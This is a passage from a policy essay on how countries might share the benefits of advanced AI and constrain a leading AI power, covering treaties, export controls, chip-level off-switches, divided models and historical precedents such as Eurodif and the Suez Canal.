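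A follower can also become dependent on access. Suppose that renting the leader's AI raised the follower's growth in the earlier example from 3% to 10% a year. In year 20, the follower would produce 673 units instead of 181, and the leader would be 28 times as rich instead of 105 times. But if the leader then cut off access, and the follower's output fell to what it would have been without AI, the follower would lose 73% of its output. In year 5, it would have lost 28%. The real losses might be smaller, because the follower would keep the factories and skills it had acquired. Still, the leader can demand more for continued access as the follower gains more from it.

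Development resources are the best protection against a cut-off, but a follower needs several of them together. Chips are of little use without engineers, and in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India still worked there. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Germany could use a shipment of chips almost immediately, while a much poorer country might first need power stations and universities.

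### The benefits that last are the hardest to contain

The resources that would narrow the gap for longest are also the most dangerous to share. A follower that knows how to train advanced models can keep improving them after the leader breaks the deal. The follower can also train a model to design biological weapons, or pass the methods to someone who will. Dennis and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, even if it turns out to be unsafe.

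Sharing technology may also intensify a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which a lagging state that would otherwise have stayed out of the race decides to compete because shared technology gives it a realistic chance of winning. A closer race is also more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Dividends don't have this effect unless the lagging state spends them on catching up.

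One compromise is to share each model after a delay. If the leader's AI improves by a factor of g each year and followers receive each model L years late, the leader stays ahead by a factor of

g^L

If AI becomes twice as capable each year, a two-year delay keeps the leader four times as capable as its followers. If it becomes ten times as capable each year, the same delay keeps the leader 100 times as capable, and limiting the lead to four times would require a delay of only about seven months. A treaty that fixed the delay in years would therefore protect followers less as progress sped up, which is when they would need it most.

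The leader could also share systems that are useful mainly for defence. The United States already gives other governments, including China, data that helps them avoid satellite collisions. The leader could similarly share AI that detects new diseases or repairs software, and a follower with secure networks would have less to fear from the leader's hackers. But a model that finds software flaws for defenders to repair can usually find them for attackers too. The leader can reduce this danger by supervising how followers use what it shares, but supervision also lets it see what they are doing and stop them.

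### Paying followers for restraint

A leader might offer benefits to change what followers do. A country with a modest AI programme could decide to stop competing or accept safety rules if the leader offered it more than its chance of winning was worth.

A 2024 proposal for American policy describes two such trades. Allies would receive monitored access to the best American models and would help stop weaponised AI from spreading. Rivals would receive defensive technology in return for halting their most dangerous AI development and not stealing American models. With less competition, American developers could spend longer on safety.

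The proposal distinguishes power from benefits, which make the recipient better off without greatly changing the balance between the two countries. It lists only benefits that are unlikely to threaten the United States' lead, so it does not include unmonitored use of the best models. A trailing country that accepted these terms would become richer and probably safer from third parties, but it would keep falling behind the United States. The proposal acknowledges that China might want real power in exchange for giving up its own programme, because otherwise the United States could break the deal and leave China with very little.

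It suggests several ways to make the promises more believable. The two sides could place valuable assets with a third party, who would hand them over if either side cheated. China could also halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart the programme if the Americans stopped paying. That would reassure China at first, but if American AI doubled in capability every year, a Chinese programme that restarted after three years would be eight times further behind than when it stopped.

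Cullen O'Keefe, who helped write the windfall clause, made a related proposal, "Chips for Peace", in 2024. A coalition of countries, probably led by the United States, would regulate its own AI developers and keep high-risk models away from non-members. Members would also receive benefits to offset the cost of regulation. The name alludes to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology.

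The offer should appeal most to countries without an advanced AI industry. They would receive benefits for promising not to build the most advanced AI, which they could not afford to build anyway. The leader would accept safety rules too, which might slow it somewhat, but it would keep building the most advanced AI.

### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known agreement of this kind. It lets the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. The other members promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members promise to help one another obtain the equipment, materials and knowledge for it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate on disarmament.

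Nearly every country has joined, and far fewer have built nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s. But Dennis and colleagues note that the inequality between the nuclear powers and everyone else has become more contentious.

The treaty's history also shows the danger of sharing lasting benefits. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by restricting sales of the most sensitive technology, even to countries that had joined the treaty and kept its rules. North Korea joined the treaty, acquired nuclear technology, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

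Two differences from nuclear technology make the bargain less attractive for AI. Inspectors can usually tell a power station from a bomb programme, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. They would find it much harder to separate the civilian and military uses of a general AI model. A country that gave up advanced AI might also be in a much worse position ten years later, whereas one that gave up nuclear weapons did not become steadily more vulnerable as the nuclear powers built more, because a few hundred warheads could already destroy it.

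### Halting the leader as well

An agreement could instead restrain everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risk of AI causing human extinction.

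The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's proposal for a joint project. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

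The treaty would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ operations using only about 4 × 10²¹, too few to require any monitoring.

Benefits play a smaller part in this proposal than in Chips for Peace. The coalition would attract members partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would deny that infrastructure to countries that stayed out. The leader would give up much more, because it could no longer extend its lead by building better AI.

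However, the draft would not close the existing gap. The leader could keep using the models it already had, while the limits on training would prevent followers from building equivalents. Followers would need access to the leader's models, which again raises the question of who can switch those models off. The leader could also keep adding robots and factories, so its economy might still grow faster than theirs.

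Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that governments are not yet willing to sign it. They also admit that a country which kept its chips could break the agreement and resume development quickly.

### Who lost access in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw access to AI. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws.

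On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all its customers, Americans included, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

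| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The general public | Selected organisations |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| July 1 | The general public | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

The letter that restored access to Mythos 5 on June 26 also covered foreigners working for Anthropic or the approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted its controls on both models on June 30, but AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that only approved organisations based in the United States could use Mythos 5. Foreign organisations were therefore the last to regain access to the model most useful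 for defending their networks.

The government was concerned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested the method and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. But the order applied equally to citizens of Britain and Japan. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that the department had not consulted other agencies first and did not have to.

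Singapore's state fund, GIC, already owned part of Anthropic, but the order made no exception for Singaporeans.

Courts may eventually limit this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated access to an AI model as an export, and that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts the legal argument, because users receive only the model's answers, not its code or weights. But the government withdrew access and then restored it before any court could settle the question. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology.

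The episode is weak evidence that the United States would use access to extort concessions. The government asked foreign countries for nothing, Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the public regained access to Fable 5 in less than three weeks. But the ban also hurt American customers, which gave the government a reason to end it quickly. Dean Ball, a former White House official quoted by LBC, expected that Anthropic's users would have to prove their citizenship in future. If AI companies build such checks, the government could cut off only foreigners, with much less harm to its own economy.

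### Licences for chips and remote computing

Chips are harder to take back than access to a model, because the buyer has them. The leader can still refuse to sell more, and American policy on chip sales changed direction twice in 2026.

In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, had normally refused these sales but would now consider them case by case. The new policy capped sales of each product to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States.

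In November, BIS restricted the other main way for Chinese companies to use such chips, which was to rent them in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on November 19, three days after BIS filed it. BIS (2026) describes it as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to evade existing limits on shipments.

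The same rule affects countries that are not American rivals. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences for advanced chips because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption. Singapore owns part of Anthropic through GIC, but a Singaporean company still needs American permission to buy chips that an American competitor in the same city may be able to import without a licence.

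Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. Washington could now offer licences to any of the five countries as a "benefit", though there is no evidence that BIS wrote the November rule for this purpose.

A follower would be less exposed if it could buy from two rival suppliers. China is the obvious alternative, but in October 2026 it drafted its own controls on AI exports. Two competing leaders would still give followers more room to bargain than one, unless each demanded that its customers avoid the other.

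### How the seabed treaty lost its technology duties

In the June and November cases, followers had no treaty to rely on. The law of the sea is an example of what can happen when they have one.

In the 1970s, many governments expected companies to start collecting metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor, but only a few industrial countries had the technology. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the deep seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind" and set up an international authority to manage them. The authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise, to work on behalf of all countries.

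Under the convention, a private company that wanted a mining contract had to promise to sell its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy an equivalent on the open market. Companies could owe developing countries a similar duty. Member governments also had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine.

President Reagan refused to sign the convention, and the forced sale of technology was one of his main objections. Several other industrial countries also stayed out. By the early 1990s, the convention was close to taking effect, but almost none of its members had the money or equipment to mine the seabed.

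A new agreement in 1994 gave the industrial countries most of what they wanted. It cancelled the duty to sell technology, so the Enterprise and developing countries would have to get it on the open market or through joint ventures. If that failed, the authority could only ask companies and their governments to cooperate. The agreement also ended the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined.

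Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still has not. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed, without waiting for the authority.

Developing countries kept some benefits. The authority still reserves certain mining areas for them and the Enterprise, and is supposed to share any revenue. They may also have given up less than it seems, because metal prices had fallen and nobody was yet mining commercially. But because mining had not begun, the countries with the technology also escaped the duty to share it before they had transferred anything. They could do this without breaking a promise, by refusing to join until the others removed the duty.

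AI followers might face the same choice between a generous treaty without the leader and a weak one with it. Unless they supplied something the leader needed, waiting would only weaken them, because the leader could keep developing AI without a treaty.

### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have promised much less than any of these proposals would require. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions, one led by the United States and one by China, that encourage countries to help poorer ones benefit from AI. Later that year, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to hold a regular UN dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly set up the dialogue and a scientific panel in August 2025, but neither can require a country to share anything.

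Many countries play little part in the other negotiations. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of seven major AI agreements and declarations made outside the UN. The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

Both leading AI powers have also offered help to poorer countries. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China promised help with infrastructure and access to AI products. In 2024 the United States announced a partnership that pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every two days in the second quarter of 2026. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that rivalry between the two countries strongly affects who receives AI's benefits. The rivalry could make both more generous for a while, but a country that received help because of it might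 lose that help if one side won.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), a paper from Oxford University's AI governance programme, proposed combining three aims: redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also set out what poorer countries would need before they could use the technology. The second and third aims are in tension, as described above, so a treaty that adopted the framework would still need someone to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to transfer. If only the leader can decide, it can also withhold whatever would help a follower catch up.

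## Devices that let minority owners stop the capability

A follower that relies on the leader's AI can lose access overnight, as users of Fable 5 did in June 2026. A blocking device gives followers similar power over the leader by letting them halt its AI, or withhold something the AI needs, if the leader breaks the deal. Followers then have some control as well as a share of the income, although they still can't choose what the leader builds.

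A 20% transfer is safe only while followers can destroy more than 20% of the leader's output, so the penalty has to grow with the leader. Stopping the leader's AI could provide such a penalty. In the growth example, the leader produces 1,379 units in year 10, but would produce only 134 at the follower's 3% growth rate. If AI explains the whole difference, it accounts for 90% of the leader's output in year 10 and 99% in year 20. A device that stopped a quarter of the leader's AI would then reduce its output by 23% in year 10 and 25% in year 20.

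The leader loses output only until it repairs or replaces what the followers stopped, but it keeps the payments permanently. Even if a halt eliminated 90% of a year's output, the leader would lose less than it saved by skipping four years of payments. A useful device must therefore be hard to replace as well as powerful.

| Device | What each partner holds | What it can do after a breach | Its force as the leader grows |
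|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres abroad | The buildings and chips on its soil | Seize them or cut the power | Keeps pace only if the same fraction stays abroad |
| Signed approval | A cryptographic key | Stop signing, which halts the centres if enough others do the same | Keeps pace until the leader removes the lock or builds without it |
| Kill switch | Access to an off-switch | Shut down data centres | The same |
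| Divided model | One part of an encrypted model | Refuse to help unlock it | Disappears once the leader has a working copy |
| Supplies | Chips, memory or chip-making machines | Stop deliveries and repairs | Decays as the leader finds substitutes |
| Hostage | An asset that the leader has handed over | Keep or destroy it | Fixed, unless the leader adds to it |

### Data centres and hostages abroad

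Bostrom suggests that an AGI company keep some data centres and models outside the United States, so that a government seizing the company would not get everything. Forethought's joint project would put half its computing capacity in the United States and half in the other founding countries.

Suppose the leader's computing capacity doubles every year. If the partners seized their half, they would set the leader back by one year. A single partner seizing its share, an eighth of that half, would set the leader back by about a month. If AI and robots later let the leader double its capacity every month, losing half would set it back by only a month.

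The leader could prepare for a seizure by keeping copies of its models at home and building new centres only there. If the capacity abroad stopped growing while the total doubled each year, the partners' share would fall from a half to a sixteenth in three years. The leader's armed forces might also retake a centre, although the partner would probably have time to wreck the chips first.

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that a party can make its promise more believable by posting a hostage, something it will lose if it breaks its word. But whoever holds the hostage may want to keep it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the ugly one, because her captor is less likely to keep her. By this reasoning, a working data centre is a poor hostage, since any government would like to own one. A centre that runs only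 with both governments' approval is better, because the partner could stop the leader from using it but could not use it alone.

A hostage of fixed value soon becomes too small to keep the leader paying. Suppose the leader in the growth example deposits 100 units, a full year's output at the start, with a neutral country and loses them if it stops paying. The first four payments under a 20% transfer add up to 124 units, so a patient leader would do better to stop paying immediately and lose the deposit. The leader would have to add to the deposit every year as its output grew to keep the promise credible.

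### Permission to keep running

Bostrom also describes a way for foreign governments to halt data centres in the United States. Each of M countries receives a cryptographic key and regularly uses it to sign a message to the centres. The centres run only while at least N signed messages arrive, so they halt when M − N + 1 countries refuse to sign. In his example, any two-thirds of the countries can stop the centres, but no country can do so alone. With nine countries, N would be four, because six refusals leave only three approvals.

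If N is high, one or two governments can halt everything, perhaps to extort money, but if it is low, the leader can break the deal and carry on with the support of a few friends. The table assumes nine foreign partners who decide independently, and its probabilities are invented. Each partner has a 5% chance in any year of refusing to sign without good reason. After a real breach, each has either a 30% or a 70% chance of signing anyway, because the leader has bribed or frightened it.

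| Approvals needed (N) | Refusals that cause a halt | Chance of an unjustified halt in a year | Chance the leader escapes a halt, if each partner is 30% likely to give in | The same, if each is 70% likely to give in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 37% | Almost none | 4% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 46% |
| 5 | 5 | Almost none | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 6 | Almost none | 27% | 97% |

Requiring seven approvals works well while the partners are fairly independent. But if they come to rely on the leader for defence, trade and AI, the leader has almost an even chance of escaping punishment under the same rule. Requiring more approvals would restore some of the protection but cause more unjustified halts. Real governments also watch one another, so the partners might all give in together, whatever the threshold.

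MacAskill's version gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI. If any founder could use its switch alone, this would be like requiring all nine approvals. The switches would also need to work without a signal from abroad, because American forces could cut the cables. Bostrom's data centres stop when messages stop arriving, so cutting the cables would halt them.

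To reduce the danger of extortion, the partners could make it easier to keep existing rules than to change them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that follow a set of rules signed by several governments. Each set expires after, say, three months. Every government must sign a new set, but a majority can extend the old one, so no single government could shut everything down by refusing to sign. But if only three governments held keys, two could still act together against the third.

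Aarne and Petrie also consider limiting the veto to chips used for AI research, so that a dispute would not shut down hospitals and power grids. A halt would then do less damage, but it would also be a weaker deterrent to a leader whose existing AI was good enough to dominate its partners.

### Locks inside the chips

The host's army could quickly remove a switch on the wall of a data centre. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across each chip, where they would be much harder to remove. Each circuit controls an essential function, such as part of the chip's ability to add numbers or route data.

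The circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever holds the signing key, which several governments could hold jointly. If the holders approve, they sign the number, which gives the circuit an allowance of operations. The allowance falls as the chip works and resets to zero whenever the chip powers up. When it runs out, the circuit stops doing its job and the chip's calculations fail. Because every approval applies to a new random number, the chip's owner can't reuse an old approval.

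Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie suggests approvals that last for days in case a connection fails, so a leader that broke the deal might be able to keep computing for a few days.

The main adversary he considers is a secret private project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a more ambitious case. This second case is the one that matters for a follower, and the leader's own companies may have designed the chips.

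Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that a state's specialised laboratories could alter individual chips but would struggle to alter thousands. A flaw hidden in the design or at the factory is a more serious danger because it would spread to every chip in a production run. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs build the protective enclosures for each other's chips and closely examine a random sample. If a batch contained 1,000 bad chips, testing one chip in a thousand would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them.

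Ansari concludes that the hardware should make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspections do, but need not prevent it. That standard is sensible if the partners have another way to punish a cheat. It is much less useful if the lock was their only means of punishment, because they could prove the breach but not stop the chips.

Fast growth helps the followers as long as every new chip has a lock. If the number of chips doubles each year, locked chips make up seven-eighths of the total after three years. If the leader then switches to making unlocked chips, the locked share falls to about a ninth after another three years. Better training methods make even a small stock of unlocked chips dangerous. If computing needs fall threefold each year, as mentioned earlier, a leader that hides a tenth of its chips can use them after about two years to train a system that once required all of them.

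Finding hidden chips is difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI located data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large facilities, so a determined search would find more. But satellites may miss sites that use less than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. As dangerous AI needs fewer chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, while controls over known sites remain workable because officials can always cut the power.

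A leader with very advanced AI could also use it to look for weaknesses in the lock or design a different kind of processor. Petrie would use several different security circuits in each chip, so that a single discovery would not defeat them all. But the followers would have to keep improving the design against an opponent whose research was speeding up, and would probably need access to comparable AI to do it.

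### A model divided among its owners

MacAskill proposes, if it proves technically feasible, to encrypt the project's models and give each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to unlock a model. Despite its majority of the ordinary votes, the United States would need five partners to open a model, and six partners could open one without it. If the United States seized the American data centres, its partners might still be able to run the latest model on their own half of the computers. This protects them better than a switch that only shuts the models down, because they would keep some of the capability.

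The weakness is that a computer must normally decrypt a model to run it. Once the founders have unlocked a model in an American data centre, whoever controls the machines may be able to copy it and use it without the partners' parts. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in 2026, proposes a sealed, tamper-resistant module that would store a model and do all its calculations inside. It warns that existing protected hardware was not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable opponents.

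Another approach is to divide the model among many participants, who train and run it together without ever assembling the whole. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes such a system, in which the pieces change periodically. Pieces from different times don't fit together, so it is hard to collect a full set. If foreign partners held enough of the pieces and withdrew them, the leader's model would stop working.

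The leader might then retrain the missing pieces. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested how much training it takes to repair a model after removing part of it. The difficulty depended more on which part was missing than on its size. A founder with a ninth of a model might therefore hold a vital part or one the leader could replace with little training.

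These devices cover only the models that the partners help to lock. The leader's engineers would still know how they trained a locked model, and could train a replacement on chips outside the scheme.

### Machines and parts the leader can't make

Supply controls need no new technology. The leader needs ASML's machines, TSMC's processors and the fast memory in AI chips. Only three companies make that memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Two of them, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. MacAskill suggests that allies that refused to supply the United States could also threaten to supply China instead.

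A chip embargo does the most damage to a leader that is growing quickly. If the leader's stock of chips would otherwise double each year, a three-year embargo leaves it with an eighth of the computing power it expected. If the stock would have grown by 30% a year, the embargo leaves it with nearly half. But the leader keeps the chips it already has, so an embargo may come too late if the leader has already built a decisive advantage. The leader can also stockpile chips beforehand.

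The suppliers would have to act together. If South Korea refused to sell memory, the American company Micron could still make some. Taiwan perhaps has the strongest position, but it relies on American support against China.

If the suppliers use this power, they also give the leader a reason to escape it. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict limits backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation. China's response to American controls is an example, although the experts Ansari cites disagree about whether its chip industry is generations behind or close to catching up. A leader with AGI could put far more engineering labour into substitutes, but it would still have to build and test complicated factories, which might give the suppliers a few more years.

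### What engineers have built

Ansari rates twenty hardware controls by how close they are to use. Governments can already inspect data centres, restrict exports and order cloud companies to cut off customers. The locks that followers would need are much further from use. Chip-based off-switches need more research. Joint cryptographic approval of training runs is speculative, with no prototype and no agreement on what happens if a government fails to respond.

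Simpler locks might be ready sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that some existing chips could support expiring licences within a year if their built-in software were changed. The H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. Such a lock might stop a smuggler, but Petrie warns that a sophisticated attacker could focus on a single weak point, so he proposes thousands of circuits.

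The more ambitious chips that Aarne and Petrie describe are also at an early stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an earlier part of the same series, says that the first versions may have to compromise on security. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, projects to develop the chips had received about $4 million, compared with the hundreds of billions that AI companies have committed to computing.

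Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between eighteen months and four years to develop chips that measure their own use, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If off-switches took as long, they would arrive after five and a half to eight years. By then, the leader in the growth example would have about four to six times the follower's output. It would have had a reason to stop paying after about four years, before the off-switches could deter it.

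Tools for tracking chips are closer to use. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says working prototypes can already verify the location of H100s. Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to detect smuggling. The American chip industry's association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

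Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would let officials choose among several methods, including periodic inspections, and give them a year to impose the requirement. Congress was still negotiating the bill in November.

These tools would show the United States where its exports had gone, but they would not let foreign governments stop American data centres. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the bill avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable chips without due process. In 2025, Reuters reported that Foster planned a separate bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The American government would control those licences, so the lock would increase its power over foreign buyers.

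### Who would agree to a lock

The leading power might have good reasons to refuse a lock on its AI that other governments control. Its hospitals, factories and armed forces would depend on those governments' approval, and an enemy that stole enough keys could shut them down or keep illegal data centres running. Ansari considers remote switches politically speculative because few states would let others disable their computers. Nuclear inspectors have no comparable power to shut down reactors.

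Aarne and Petrie argue that some states would nevertheless keep such an agreement. They model two evenly matched blocs and give the existing balance of power a value of 1. Winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth nothing. Breaking the agreement is then worth

1.5 × 0.9 × the chance of winning

so a bloc should break it only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning. That is reassuring for two blocs with similar capabilities. But a leader that is pulling away might expect to win nine times out of ten, which makes breaking the agreement worth about 1.2. At those odds, the risk of catastrophe would have to be above 26% to hold it back.

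The lock can also create new reasons to act first. A leader that expects to break the deal has reason to seize the data centres before the lock is working, or to build a second set in secret. Followers that discover the second set may halt the locked data centres while doing so would still set the leader back. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which one state secretly frees its own chips and then refuses to sign approvals for everyone else's. They think an agreement that relies on inspections may be more stable than one that relies on locks, because everyone can respond as soon as they detect a breach. A follower with few chips of its own, though, would pose little threat by resuming the race.

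Followers have the best chance of getting a lock while the leader still needs their supplies. The Netherlands, for example, could make further sales of chip-making machines conditional on locks in the chips that the machines produce. It would be trading its power to withhold machines, which is likely to fade, for a power over chips that could grow with the leader's computing capacity. But it can do this only once someone has built a lock that both governments trust.

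## What happened to past owners who held a share without control

No government yet controls another country's AI, but many governments and companies have owned part of something valuable that others ran or could seize. Iran, Britain, Russia and a Chinese company all held claims of this kind, and during a political crisis each lost the use of what it owned. Members of the European Coal and Steel Community, by contrast, gained some control over one another's industries without owning any part of them.

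### Iran's tenth of a French uranium plant

In the 1970s, France and several partners set up a company called Eurodif to enrich uranium, which means raising the proportion of the isotope that reactors burn. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* says that in 1974 the shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million towards future enrichment. Iran also owned a tenth of Eurodif indirectly, through its 40% stake in a French-Iranian company called Sofidif. A report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* lists Sofidif as the owner of 25% of Eurodif.

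Eurodif's plant stood in southern France, and only French law governed it. Its foreign partners had no access to the enrichment technology, whereas Intelsat's members had free use of the satellite system's technical information. Arms Control Today points out that the lack of access made it hard for Eurodif's partners to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new equipment.

Iran broke the arrangement first, cancelling its orders and stopping payment after the revolution of 1979 because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. The plant began operating that same year. Iran then demanded its loan back, and France replied that Iran owed money for the cancelled orders. France made a first repayment in 1986, while Lebanese groups with ties to Iran were holding French hostages and the loan was one subject of talks between the two governments. They reached a full settlement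 only at the end of 1991.

Iran received $1.6 billion in all. By then, American consumer prices had risen to about 2.8 times their 1974 level, so the money bought roughly three-fifths of what the original loan would have bought in 1974.

Iran had also changed its mind about nuclear power and asked for enriched uranium under the old contract. Although Iran still held its indirect share, France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Eurodif never delivered fuel to Iran. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) later explained that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no right to take uranium and no access to technology. Sofidif could only take part in Eurodif's supervisory board and pass on dividends. By then the dividends had also stopped, because a United Nations resolution had frozen the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

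Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must enrich uranium itself. Shared plants are meant partly to have the opposite effect, by guaranteeing countries a supply so that they have less reason to build their own.

### Britain's shares in the Suez Canal

The Suez Canal opened in 1869. A company founded by the French entrepreneur Ferdinand de Lesseps had the right to run it for 99 years. Egypt's ruler, the khedive Ismail, owned 176,602 of the company's 400,000 shares, but by November 1875 he was nearly bankrupt. The British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, bought the shares for just under £4 million, which he borrowed from the Rothschild bank.

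Ismail had already signed away the dividends until 1894, so Egypt agreed to pay Britain 5% of the purchase price each year in the meantime. Britain's income therefore depended on a government that stopped paying its other creditors within months.

Britain's 44% stake in the Suez Canal Company gave it little power. The company's rules gave one vote for every 25 shares but limited each shareholder to ten votes, so Britain had no more votes than an owner of 250 shares. Without the limit, it would have had more than 7,000. Britain received three of the 24 seats on the board. The head office was in Paris, and the canal ran through Egyptian territory, although about three-quarters of the traffic was British.

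In 1882 nationalist army officers led by Ahmed Urabi dominated the Egyptian government. Britain bombarded Alexandria in July, seized the canal in August despite de Lesseps's protests, and defeated the Egyptian army in September. Historians disagree about whether Britain acted mainly to protect the canal, the Europeans who had lent Egypt money, or its own prestige. Prime Minister William Gladstone, who ordered the invasion, had more than a third of his investments in Egyptian bonds. Like the shareholders in the Long Parliament, Britain had money at stake under a government it did not trust and used force to gain control.

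British troops stayed for 74 years. Just before the First World War, the shares were worth about ten times what Disraeli had paid for them.

The last British soldiers left the canal zone on 13 June 1956. Six weeks later, on 26 July, President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company, a few days after the United States and Britain had withdrawn their offers to help finance the Aswan dam. He promised to pay shareholders the latest closing price on the Paris stock exchange. Britain and France, acting with Israel, invaded that autumn, but the United States refused to support the falling pound until they agreed to leave. Egypt responded to the invasion by sinking ships in the canal, which did not fully reopen until April 1957.

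In 1958 Egypt settled with the company, agreeing to pay it 28.3 million Egyptian pounds (about $81 million) and let it keep its assets abroad. The shareholders did fairly well, since their right to run the canal would have ended in 1968 anyway. Egypt settled partly because Britain and the United States had frozen Egyptian money in their banks. The freeze seems to have helped the shareholders more than the invasion did, but neither returned the canal to them.

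### Russia's reserves in Belgium

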